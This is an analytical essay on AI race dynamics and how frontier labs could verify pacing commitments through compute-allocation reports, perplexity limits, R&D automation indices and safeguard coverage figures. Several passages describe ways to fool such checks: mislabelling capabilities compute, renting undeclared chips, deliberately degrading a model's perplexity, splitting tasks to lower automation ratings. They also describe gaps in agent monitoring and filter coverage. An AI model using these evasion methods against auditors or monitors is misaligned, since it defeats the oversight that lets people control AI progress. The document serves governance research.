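*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

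Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Capability ranges from 0 to | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
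| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close the two teams are. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, and its payoff would also be just under 0.2, so it stays behind. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by overtaking. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

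The bottom row of the table, where teams differ little in capability and enmity is low, is an exception in that public information is safer than private. Having no information is safest in every row, but AI labs can no longer choose that, because they have a fair idea of their own capability and can test their rivals' released models. The useful comparison for them is therefore between the last two columns.

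The model leaves out most of the purposes of a weekly report, because its teams make no promises, race only once, and cannot respond if another team cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues say that coordination might let teams agree to avoid the race to the bottom, but they warn that secrecy about capabilities can hinder the trust such an agreement needs.

They also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states racing for a powerful military technology such as advanced AI. The leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is "decisiveness", or how strongly a small lead in performance affects a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time when *m*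 is 10.

Public information about capabilities can reveal that the two states are far apart in capability, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge.

A state can also race because it does not know that its rival is making little progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which hurried partly because the American government did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, made a similar comparison in July 2026, warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments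 to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported.

It is unclear how much a lead in the race between AI labs matters. The leading American labs are often close together, and a lab that falls behind can catch up with its next model, which suggests that a small lead matters little. But recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few weeks into a much larger one, because the lab with the best model would also have the best tool for building the next. Knowing that a rival was close would be most dangerous in that situation, and the threat of later punishment would no longer work.

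*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants, and its title gives the main finding. If labs behave the same way, learning that a rival has pulled ahead could make a lab less careful. But people playing an idealised game have no colleagues to object, no regulators to fear and no real disaster to avoid, so the result is only a modest reason to expect the same of a company.

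### Can a report show compliance without showing position?

The repeated game gives labs a reason to show their compliance, meaning whether they have kept their promises, because a rival can respond to a broken promise only if it knows about it. In the race models, the risk comes mainly from labs showing their position, or how far ahead or behind they are.

A lab can sometimes check a rival's compliance by looking at the rival's capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, firms promise to keep their capability at a safe level. Seeing a rival's capability sooner makes restraint easier in that game, because play continues and each firm can respond to what it sees.

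News of an accident can also make a rival more careful by showing what could go wrong, even if the rival doesn't know which lab is ahead. OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack probably prompted Anthropic to review its own tests in this way.

Promises to do something are the easiest to report on without revealing a lab's competitive position. An evaluator can confirm that a lab ran its safety tests and keep the scores private. She could also check whether a lab observed the waiting period that Amodei suggests before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. She would need to know when the model was ready, but could tell rivals only that the lab had waited long enough.

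Promises not to do something reveal more to rivals. In the invented case, Lab B learns each week whether Lab A has run a training job above the agreed threshold. As long as the answer is no, Lab B knows that Lab A has not started pretraining its next model. From the first yes, Lab B learns which week the run began, and if such runs usually take about three months, it can guess when the model will be ready. With quarterly reports, Lab B would know the start date only to within 13 weeks. Weekly reporting helps to deter cheating, but it also shows rivals more about each other's progress.

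The evaluator could hide much of this by telling Lab B only whether Lab A had run a job that broke the promise. The answer would be no before the run began, and would stay no afterwards if Lab A had closed its security gaps first. But Lab B would then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement that the gaps were closed. Under the original question, Lab B would at least know when a run had started and could ask why.

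When labs agree to a limit on capability, it is hard for them to report compliance without revealing something about their position in the race. When a lab reports that it is below the limit, rivals learn the most it can have achieved. This reveals little if the limit is far above every lab's best model, but such a limit also slows nobody down. If several labs are right up against the limit and all report that they have complied, they learn that none is far ahead. That does little harm while the agreement lasts. If it collapsed, the labs would start racing with almost equal capabilities and would know it, which is the most dangerous situation in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

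Some agreements require labs to know each other's position in the race. If the leader has promised to wait until a trailing lab catches up, both must know how far apart they are. OpenAI's plan to publish its models' perplexity would give rivals this kind of information directly. Labs could use it to agree on when the leader should wait, but without such an agreement they might mainly use it to judge how hard they need to race.

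## How would a regular report of computing use work?

To show that it is holding back capabilities research, a lab would have to show how it uses its chips. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, including experiments, data generation and training. Under Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure, rivals would learn what share of a lab's computing power, or compute, goes into this research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) made the general case for such reports on 10 November. Eight days later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out the steps and proposed a cap on the share. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

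Larsen and Dean say that a lab can slow down only by using less of some input, such as compute or researchers' time, or by adopting a safeguard that makes it use its inputs less efficiently. In either case, the lab could cheat by ignoring the limit or safeguard on some of its chips and hiding or misreporting them, which is why Larsen and Dean argue for tracking chips. Lifland gives the example of a rule that makes a lab wait before using a new model internally, as Amodei later suggested. To confirm that none of the lab's chips ran the model during the wait, an auditor would have to know what all of them were doing.

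Larsen and Dean mention a report every two weeks as one possibility. They do not ask for a weekly one.

### From a log of jobs to a set of percentages

The lab would first build a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours of chip time, when the job ran and who ran it. For a research job, the lab would add the code and datasets. For a customer's request, it would add the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange is used in training. It would also store the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to keep any text. One example entry in the paper is a research job of 96,000 chip-hours, listed with an employee's username, a training script and a dataset.

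The entries would also link to one another. An AI agent can start a job, and the job can start more agents, so the entry for a research job would name the agent that started it and everything the job started. Without these links, a coding agent that ran experiments overnight could look much like one that was fixing the payroll software.

A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so the lab would convert all its chip-hours to one unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip. It would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and estimate how much compute sat idle. Idle compute includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that the lab has not started using.

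Lab A, an invented example, owns 20,000 H100s and 12,000 newer chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Together they are equivalent to 50,000 H100s, which provide 8.4 million H100-hours in a week. For simplicity, each job keeps the same chips all week.

| Work | Chips | H100-hours | Share | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 8,000 new | 3,360,000 | 40% | Capabilities |
| Experiments on algorithms and data | 6,000 H100s | 1,008,000 | 12% | Capabilities |
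| Coding agents helping with the experiments | 2,000 H100s | 336,000 | 4% | Capabilities |
| Answering customers | 3,000 new and 7,500 H100s | 2,520,000 | 30% | Serving customers |
| Filters against misuse | 1,500 H100s | 252,000 | 3% | Safeguard classifiers |
| Safety research | 2,000 H100s | 336,000 | 4% | Non-capabilities |
| Spares, repairs and unused racks | 1,000 new and 1,000 H100s | 588,000 | 7% | Idle |

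Suppose Lab A later trains on a tenth of its customers' conversations. It would then move three percentage points from serving customers to capabilities in its report. The new figures would be 59% for capabilities, 27% for serving customers, 3% for safeguard classifiers, 4% for non-capabilities research and 7% idle.

The conversion rate between old and new chips affects the share of compute a lab reports for each kind of work. Excluding customers' conversations, capabilities work occupies half of Lab A's chips but 56% of its compute, because the training run uses the newer chips. If Lab A rated a new chip as equal to an old one, it could report 50%. Larsen and Dean propose that labs publish their conversion rates so that rivals can object to an implausible one. But labs might choose different rates in good faith, since a new chip may be 2.5 times as fast as an old one at training and four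 times as fast at answering customers.

### Do the printed shares add up?

Larsen and Dean illustrate their report with an invented lab, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% (inferred) |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
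| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** |

The five main shares in the first version add up to 98%. The other 2% is a small box marked "trained on", for customer use that the lab later turns into training material. One caption for the chart describes this 2% as part of the 19% for serving customers. But the box must be separate, because the chart would otherwise total only 98%, and because the paper's 66% total for capabilities is the 64% share plus this 2%.

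In the second version, the main shares add up to 99% and the capabilities total is 20%. The missing 1% is presumably the same box, although rounding could also explain it.

The lab frees 46 percentage points of its computing power by cutting capabilities work. Of these, 32 go to serving customers, seven to safeguard classifiers and seven to non-capabilities research. A lab that slowed down this way could therefore sell most of the computing power it freed, if customers wanted that much more of its existing models. This would cost the lab much less than leaving the chips idle. But the lab could spend the extra income on more chips, and then do more capabilities research without raising that research's share of its computing power.

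The think tank IFP had proposed a similar shift in August 2026, though only for automated AI research that crosses a risk threshold. The proposal would give labs an incentive to move people and compute from that research into deployment, new applications and safety. IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

### What would the lab publish, and what would the auditor check?

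The lab would report the shares and the conversion rates, and explain how it made and audited its estimate. It would list possible mistakes and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use.

Such a sample would be good at exposing large-scale mislabelling. Suppose the lab in the second example uses 5% of its compute for capabilities work that it disguises as non-capabilities research. That work would make up almost half of the 11% it reports in this category, so about 14 of the 30 descriptions should be about it. But a project that used 1% of the category's compute would have only a 26% chance of appearing in any one report. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise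 capabilities work.

Lifland says the auditor has to confirm that the chips she can see are doing what the lab claims, and that the lab is not using any others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon, and notes that few companies own enough of it to matter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether a chip's electric current matches the work its owner has declared, but in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) considers the technical tools not yet ready to deploy.

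An auditor who saw only the published percentages could do little to check them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking a total, such as the share of compute used for training, would be enough for agreements between countries like the United States and China. Larsen and Dean's auditor could do more, because she could test individual entries in the log that the percentages come from.

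Even so, Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A lab that only publishes its shares has little to gain by faking them, but once it has promised to stay under a cap, it gains from every hour of capabilities research it can label as something else. Larsen and Dean believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with this incentive.

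How good that is depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means six percentage points of the lab's total compute, a lab that reports 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, or 40% more than it reports. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share could be just under 16%. A rival deciding whether to slow down could easily accept the smaller error, but might not accept the larger one.

Larsen and Dean also want labs to publish the report where a false statement would have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that labs publish under California's law. Later, labs could include the figures in their financial disclosures, or regulators could require them directly. Anthropic may be the easiest lab to hold accountable for its figures, because its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in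 AI Development* (2026).

Executives could still lie, and staff could hide a project from them. But Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive who might be liable for the figures would want her own people to check them thoroughly first.

### Would a 15% cap buy a year?

Larsen and Dean propose that labs limit the share of compute they spend on capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap adopted in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by recursive self-improvement. The cap would be stricter than their second example, in which labs still spend 20% of their compute on capabilities.

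A simple calculation gives a delay of similar size. Cutting capabilities work from 66% of a lab's compute to 15% reduces the compute for that work by a factor of 4.4, or slightly more than two doublings. If the lab's total compute doubles every six months, capabilities work will regain its old level of compute after about 13 months, and will then stay about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. If the total doubles every year, the delay is about 26 months, and if it doubles every four months, the delay is less than nine months.

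This calculation measures the delay in compute, not in capability. A lab with fewer chips for experiments would discover better algorithms more slowly, so the real delay could be longer. But the lab would probably drop its least promising experiments first and lose less progress than the cut in compute suggests. Both effects could change if AI agents start to do most of the research. Larsen and Dean's one-year figure is therefore a guess at the rough size of the delay.

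They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent and that they are "not very confident in any given detail". They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, but valuable because it would give governments time to adopt a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

The estimate also doesn't cover what happens if only American labs slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but not erase it, even though it puts that lead at six or seven months, which is shorter than a year's delay. Chinese labs are short of chips, and they make much of their progress by following American labs closely. Each step up in capability also takes many times more compute than the last, so labs that give up a large share of their compute lose less ground than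 one might expect. If that is right, a cap would be safer for American labs to adopt, but it would also gain less time.

A cap could also make a later race faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raised this concern about another AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, the stockpiled chips would speed up the explosion the pause was meant to prevent. The same could happen here on a smaller scale, because a lab in Larsen and Dean's second example could more than triple its capabilities research by going back to its old shares, and it would also have the chips it had bought in the meantime.

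A complete stop would be easier to check than a cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running models. Auditors would not have to decide which research counts as capabilities work. But safety researchers would also lose their chips, so VCAD proposes a milder slowdown, even though auditors would then have to classify research, which is harder.

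### Which jobs are hard to classify?

Some safety research also makes models more capable. A model that follows instructions more reliably, for example, is both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean count all such work as capabilities research, because they define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects".

This rule closes an obvious loophole, but it means useful safety work has to share the same 15% with ordinary capabilities research. A lab under commercial pressure might well cut the safety work first.

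The definitions also leave room for argument. Larsen and Dean define non-capabilities research as research with "minimal" side effects on capabilities, which still allows some effect. Suppose a lab spends 13% of its compute on plain capabilities research and 5% on safety research that slightly improves capabilities. Under a strict definition it has used 18% and broken the cap, but under a looser one it has used 13% and complied. Larsen and Dean admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from compute classed as non-capabilities research. That is reasonable for judging whether AI progress has slowed, but two rivals who suspect each other of cheating would need to agree on the boundary beforehand.

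Customers' conversations raise a different problem because a lab can train on them. Under the paper's rule, if a lab trains on these conversations, or on paraphrases of them, the compute used to produce them counts as capabilities work. A lab could object that it would have answered those customers anyway, so the training data took almost no extra compute. But without the rule, it could generate as much training data as it liked and report the compute as customer service. If capabilities work were capped at 15% of compute, a lab that spent 51% of its compute on customers could not train on even a third of their conversations, because that third would account for 17%.

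A lab might answer a customer in January and decide only in March to train on the conversation. Its January report would then be too low, so the lab would have to correct it or count the compute in March. When a lab has promised a customer not to keep any text, the auditor has no transcript to check. The lab could use this to hide AI research that the customer is secretly doing for it. Lifland lists this among the things an auditor would have to rule out.

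She would also have to check that the lab was not using another company's models for its research. Two labs could each run their research agents on the other's public model, and each would record the other's research as serving customers. Each report would be accurate about the lab's own chips but would understate how much capabilities research the lab was doing.

### What if the lab uses chips it has not declared?

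A lab could hide even more by renting chips. Suppose Lab A uses exactly 15% of its declared compute, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, for capabilities research, but secretly rents the equivalent of another 5,000 for training. The true share is then about 23%. Adding a tenth to its total compute would give the lab two thirds more for capabilities research than it reported.

Larsen and Dean list outside compute and mislabelled research among the forms of cheating that worry them most, partly because neither requires an outright lie. Staff might move a project to a partner's data centre for convenience and never ask whether it belonged in the log. They recommend that each lab state explicitly in every report that it is doing neither. This would make lying riskier and give honest executives a reason to ask their staff, but it would not help an auditor find the outside chips.

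Labs can rent a large share of their compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese labs get about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, and that the share is a third for chips suited to training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. A US rule issued on 16 November, and effective three days later, requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of access. If a data centre will not answer questions about its customers, the government may treat it as a possible violator. A similar rule for every large customer would help auditors find a lab's rented chips, but this one covers only Chinese-owned companies and, for now, only data centres outside the United States.

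### Can a lab advance without raising its share?

A lab can also speed up its capabilities research while reporting honestly. If that research stays at 15% of the lab's compute and the total doubles, the research gets twice as much compute. The lab also needs less compute for a given result over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes how better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for each result while the total doubles, the lab can do four times as much capabilities research with the same 15% share.

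One remedy is to limit the amount of compute instead of the share. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for research and development. A lab could not get around that cap by buying more chips. To check compliance, rivals would need the lab's total in H100-hours as well as the percentages, so they would also learn more about the lab's size.

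Neither kind of cap accounts for better algorithms. But the AI Futures Project's cap would slow their discovery, because it covers experiments as well as training runs. Lifland considers the limit on experiments essential. If labs delay only their training runs, they keep finding better methods and build up what he calls a "software overhang", which could lead to a sudden burst of progress once training resumes. In the meantime, China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread to other developers. A cap on experiments would do nothing about methods that a lab learned from published research or new staff, so the cap would probably have to fall over time to keep the same effect.

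### What would a weekly figure show?

A quarterly average can hide a burst of training. Suppose a lab has a 15% cap on the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research. It uses 5% on experiments every week and also wants to train a new model. The training run would take 13 weeks with 10% of the lab's compute, or two weeks with 65%. Capabilities research averages 15% over the quarter either way, so the quarterly reports would be identical, even though the faster run finishes eleven weeks sooner.

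Weekly reports would show two weeks at 70%. With three days of checking, as before, rivals would learn of the burst four days before the run ended. With a report every two weeks, they would learn of it only after the run had finished.

Whether the burst breaks the agreement depends on the period over which the labs average their computing use. A strict weekly cap would rule it out, but would also forbid a harmless run that needed 20% for one week and nothing for the next three. Small weekly changes might mean little. If the error is six percentage points, rivals could not know whether a rise from 14% to 17% was real or a mistake in classification.

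More frequent reports would also make random sampling more effective. A disguised project that used 1% of the non-capabilities category would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in ten reports. Ten reports would take a lab ten weeks if it reported weekly, 20 weeks if fortnightly, and two and a half years if quarterly.

Quarterly figures are also too infrequent to check some promises. Lifland describes conditional pacing, in which a lab slows down only while a certain condition holds, such as a poor result in a risk assessment. A lab might slow down for a single week while its rivals do not, and a quarterly average would hide this.

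Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run would have been a good test of such a report. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that the company's smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time. If Anthropic had moved the chips meant for the run to experiments, its capabilities share would have stayed the same each week, since pretraining and experiments both count as capabilities work. If the share had fallen in November and stayed down until January, rivals could have used the drop to measure how much research Anthropic was giving up.

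## What else could labs report, and can the figures be compared?

A compute report shows how much compute a lab uses for capabilities research, but not what the research achieves or whether the lab tests its models and monitors its AI agents. Labs could report other figures to fill these gaps. A figure suits a weekly report if it closely tracks what the lab promised, can change within a week, means the same thing at every lab and is hard to distort.

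### How well does a model predict text?

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that, in a four-token passage, a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these numbers, without their minus signs, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. Their average, 0.80, is the log-perplexity. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* defines perplexity as the exponential of this average, which here is about 2.2. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

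On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use this measure to compare their models and set common limits. He published OpenAI's own scores, starting with GPT-3.5, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to the Hindustan Times, the scores measure how well each model, after only its initial training, predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of the training data.

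| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot predict |

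The middle column is a geometric average and assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

Pachocki wants labs to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects today's main auditing methods to work less well as scores fall, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. But he named no limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

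Such a limit would cover only pretraining, but much of a model's ability comes from post-training, the later phases in which it learns to reason and carry out tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from post-training, so a weekly perplexity report would not have shown it.

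Pachocki concedes this weakness, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think it could be serious (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They find it plausible that labs could build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models through post-training alone. That system could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit.

It is also unclear how closely ability follows the score. Mowshowitz questions whether better prediction caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

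Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to bring larger increases in intelligence. Labs that set limits at equal intervals might therefore allow a much bigger increase in intelligence at the last step than at the first.

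The score can change within a week, but only while a lab is pretraining a model. Each lab could report the lowest score of any model it had in training, and rivals would then see the score approaching the limit before it got there. They would also learn how well the training run was going. Pachocki accepts that even the scores he has published give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

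### Can two labs compare their perplexity?

Labs split text into tokens differently, which distorts the comparison. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 800 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.64 and seems to be past the window that worries Pachocki.

Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on the raw score would therefore stop Anthropic first. Boaz Barak and other OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that labs could easily adjust for the difference.

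One adjustment is to divide by the passage's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of the number of tokens. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.20 per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested that labs may need to report scores this way.

Microsoft has already made one direct comparison. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the score of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case.

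Most outsiders have neither OpenAI's code nor its unreleased models, so they cannot check its scores. Even if every lab could use the same code, a model trained on similar code would have an advantage. Pachocki acknowledges that skill at predicting code is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all frontier labs.

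At first, Mowshowitz would accept figures that cannot be compared across labs, because he is most interested in how one company's models change over time. If a lab keeps the same tokenizer and test data and its score falls from 0.80 to 0.76, rivals learn that its pretraining has improved, but not whether it is ahead of them. He wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, though he suspects securities law makes this risky until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

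### How could a lab distort its score?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* (2025) applies it to the tests that AI companies use to advertise their models. Companies reportedly pay experts large sums to write training examples for a particular test, which can improve a model's score on that test more than its general ability.

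A perplexity limit would give labs the opposite incentive, because a lab close to the limit would want its model to look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it.

An auditor would spot that trick at once, but a lab could use a subtler one. Suppose a model scores 0.68, and its developer trains it to give one token in every hundred a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5. Its score would rise to about 0.72, above the window, though the model may be almost as useful as before.

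To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data. They might also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities came back. Some cases would still be hard to judge. If a lab trained its model to predict several tokens at once, for example, auditors might not know whether it did so because this works better or because it raises the official score.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks perplexity is very easy to game and would rather cap compute. Davidmanheim thinks the perplexity of a pretrained model is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a lab deliberately sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other ways to slow AI progress, but would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect outsiders would notice the worst abuses and labs could then improve the standard.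 A limit that labs can amend after each abuse would probably work for a voluntary agreement, as long as no single abuse gives a lab a decisive lead.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Labs that promise to limit recursive self-improvement would need to show how far they have automated their research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, along with figures on how it monitors its agents and divides its compute. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes these as ways to communicate the pace of AI development.

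The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic looked through internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes part of this process.

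Claude did 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The AL4 share rose by about one percentage point a week on average. A weekly report could show the trend, but a change of one point between two reports might easily come from errors in the ratings. Anthropic could also change the index by accident if it switched to a newer rating model, though it could guard against this by having the new model re-rate some old records. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

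OpenAI measures how much time agents spend working, while Anthropic's figure covers only work that AI leads. OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Agents therefore account for about 76% of the working days, almost three times Anthropic's 26%. But OpenAI's figure includes time that agents spend on small jobs under close direction, so the two figures do not show which company has automated more of its research.

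Two labs could use the same scale and get different answers if one counts tasks and the other counts the time they would take a person. Suppose AI leads 26 of a lab's 100 tasks, and each of those would take a person one day, while each of the other 74 would take three. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 10% of the work measured in days.

None of these figures shows how much faster research is going. METR (2026) notes that it is hard to compare AI's known contributions with human effort, and that people mostly report successes. The pace of capability gains is a more direct sign, but outsiders see it only after a lab has built the better model, which is too late for a weekly warning. Outsiders would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of human research and extra compute.

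A lab that had promised to keep AI-led work below 30% could easily report a figure under the limit. An employee could break one general instruction into five narrower ones, which would move the task from AL4 to AL3 without slowing it down. This would not be dishonest if the labs had never agreed how closely a person must direct the work.

### Which facts about automated research would be more useful?

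IFP listed other possible disclosures in August 2026, as part of 23 recommendations on automated AI research. It wants companies to publish information on the science of AI, their models' ability to do AI research, how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks, and how they intend their models to behave.

Some of these measures would suit a regular report between labs better than a single automation index. One is how a lab divides its compute between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people. Another is how often people review each type of task or step in. If people reviewed one in 20 of a lab's AI-designed experiments this week and one in 50 the next, rivals would have an early sign of weakening oversight. The lab could take both measures from its records, although a quick click on an "approve" button should not count as a review.

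IFP also wants labs to disclose how far their best internal models are ahead of their public ones. That disclosure would have revealed Anthropic's Model 2 before the company's risk report did. The gap may stay the same for weeks and then jump when a lab finishes a new model, so labs could report it whenever it changes.

IFP recommends that labs publish these figures voluntarily. It would limit legal requirements to disclosure of risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, and to whistleblower protection. It considers the commercial risk manageable, partly because frontier labs probably already know most of the industry's general technical trends. That reason is less convincing for a lab's own figures. For those, IFP argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, but a lab's managers may not agree.

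### Are the safeguards switched on?

Labs could report directly on whether they are taking the precautions they promised. One useful figure is the share of AI agents' work that a monitor checks, especially when the agents can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic says a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

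That 100% covers only one platform. If a tenth of a lab's agents worked elsewhere without a monitor, the figure for the whole lab would be 90%. Labs would therefore have to agree that the total includes every place where their agents can work.

The total should also come from a system separate from the safety filter. If a lab's servers record 10 million conversations in a week and its filter records 9.7 million, the other 300,000 may have bypassed the filter. This comparison might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters within a week, if the servers' records included the contractors' chats.

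A weekly figure makes short failures easier to see. If a monitor stops for three hours and the agents work at a steady rate, weekly coverage falls to 98.2%, but quarterly coverage is still 99.9%. If 30,000 agents are working during those three hours, they do 90,000 agent-hours of unmonitored work. A lab could also report each safeguard it had switched off, for how long and for how many agents, so that readers could see dangerous gaps even when the average was good.

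A monitor with full coverage can still work poorly. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or at least 21,000. A lower figure the next month could mean that the agents were behaving better or that the monitor was missing more. Labs could test their monitors with staged misbehaviour and report how much of it the monitors caught.

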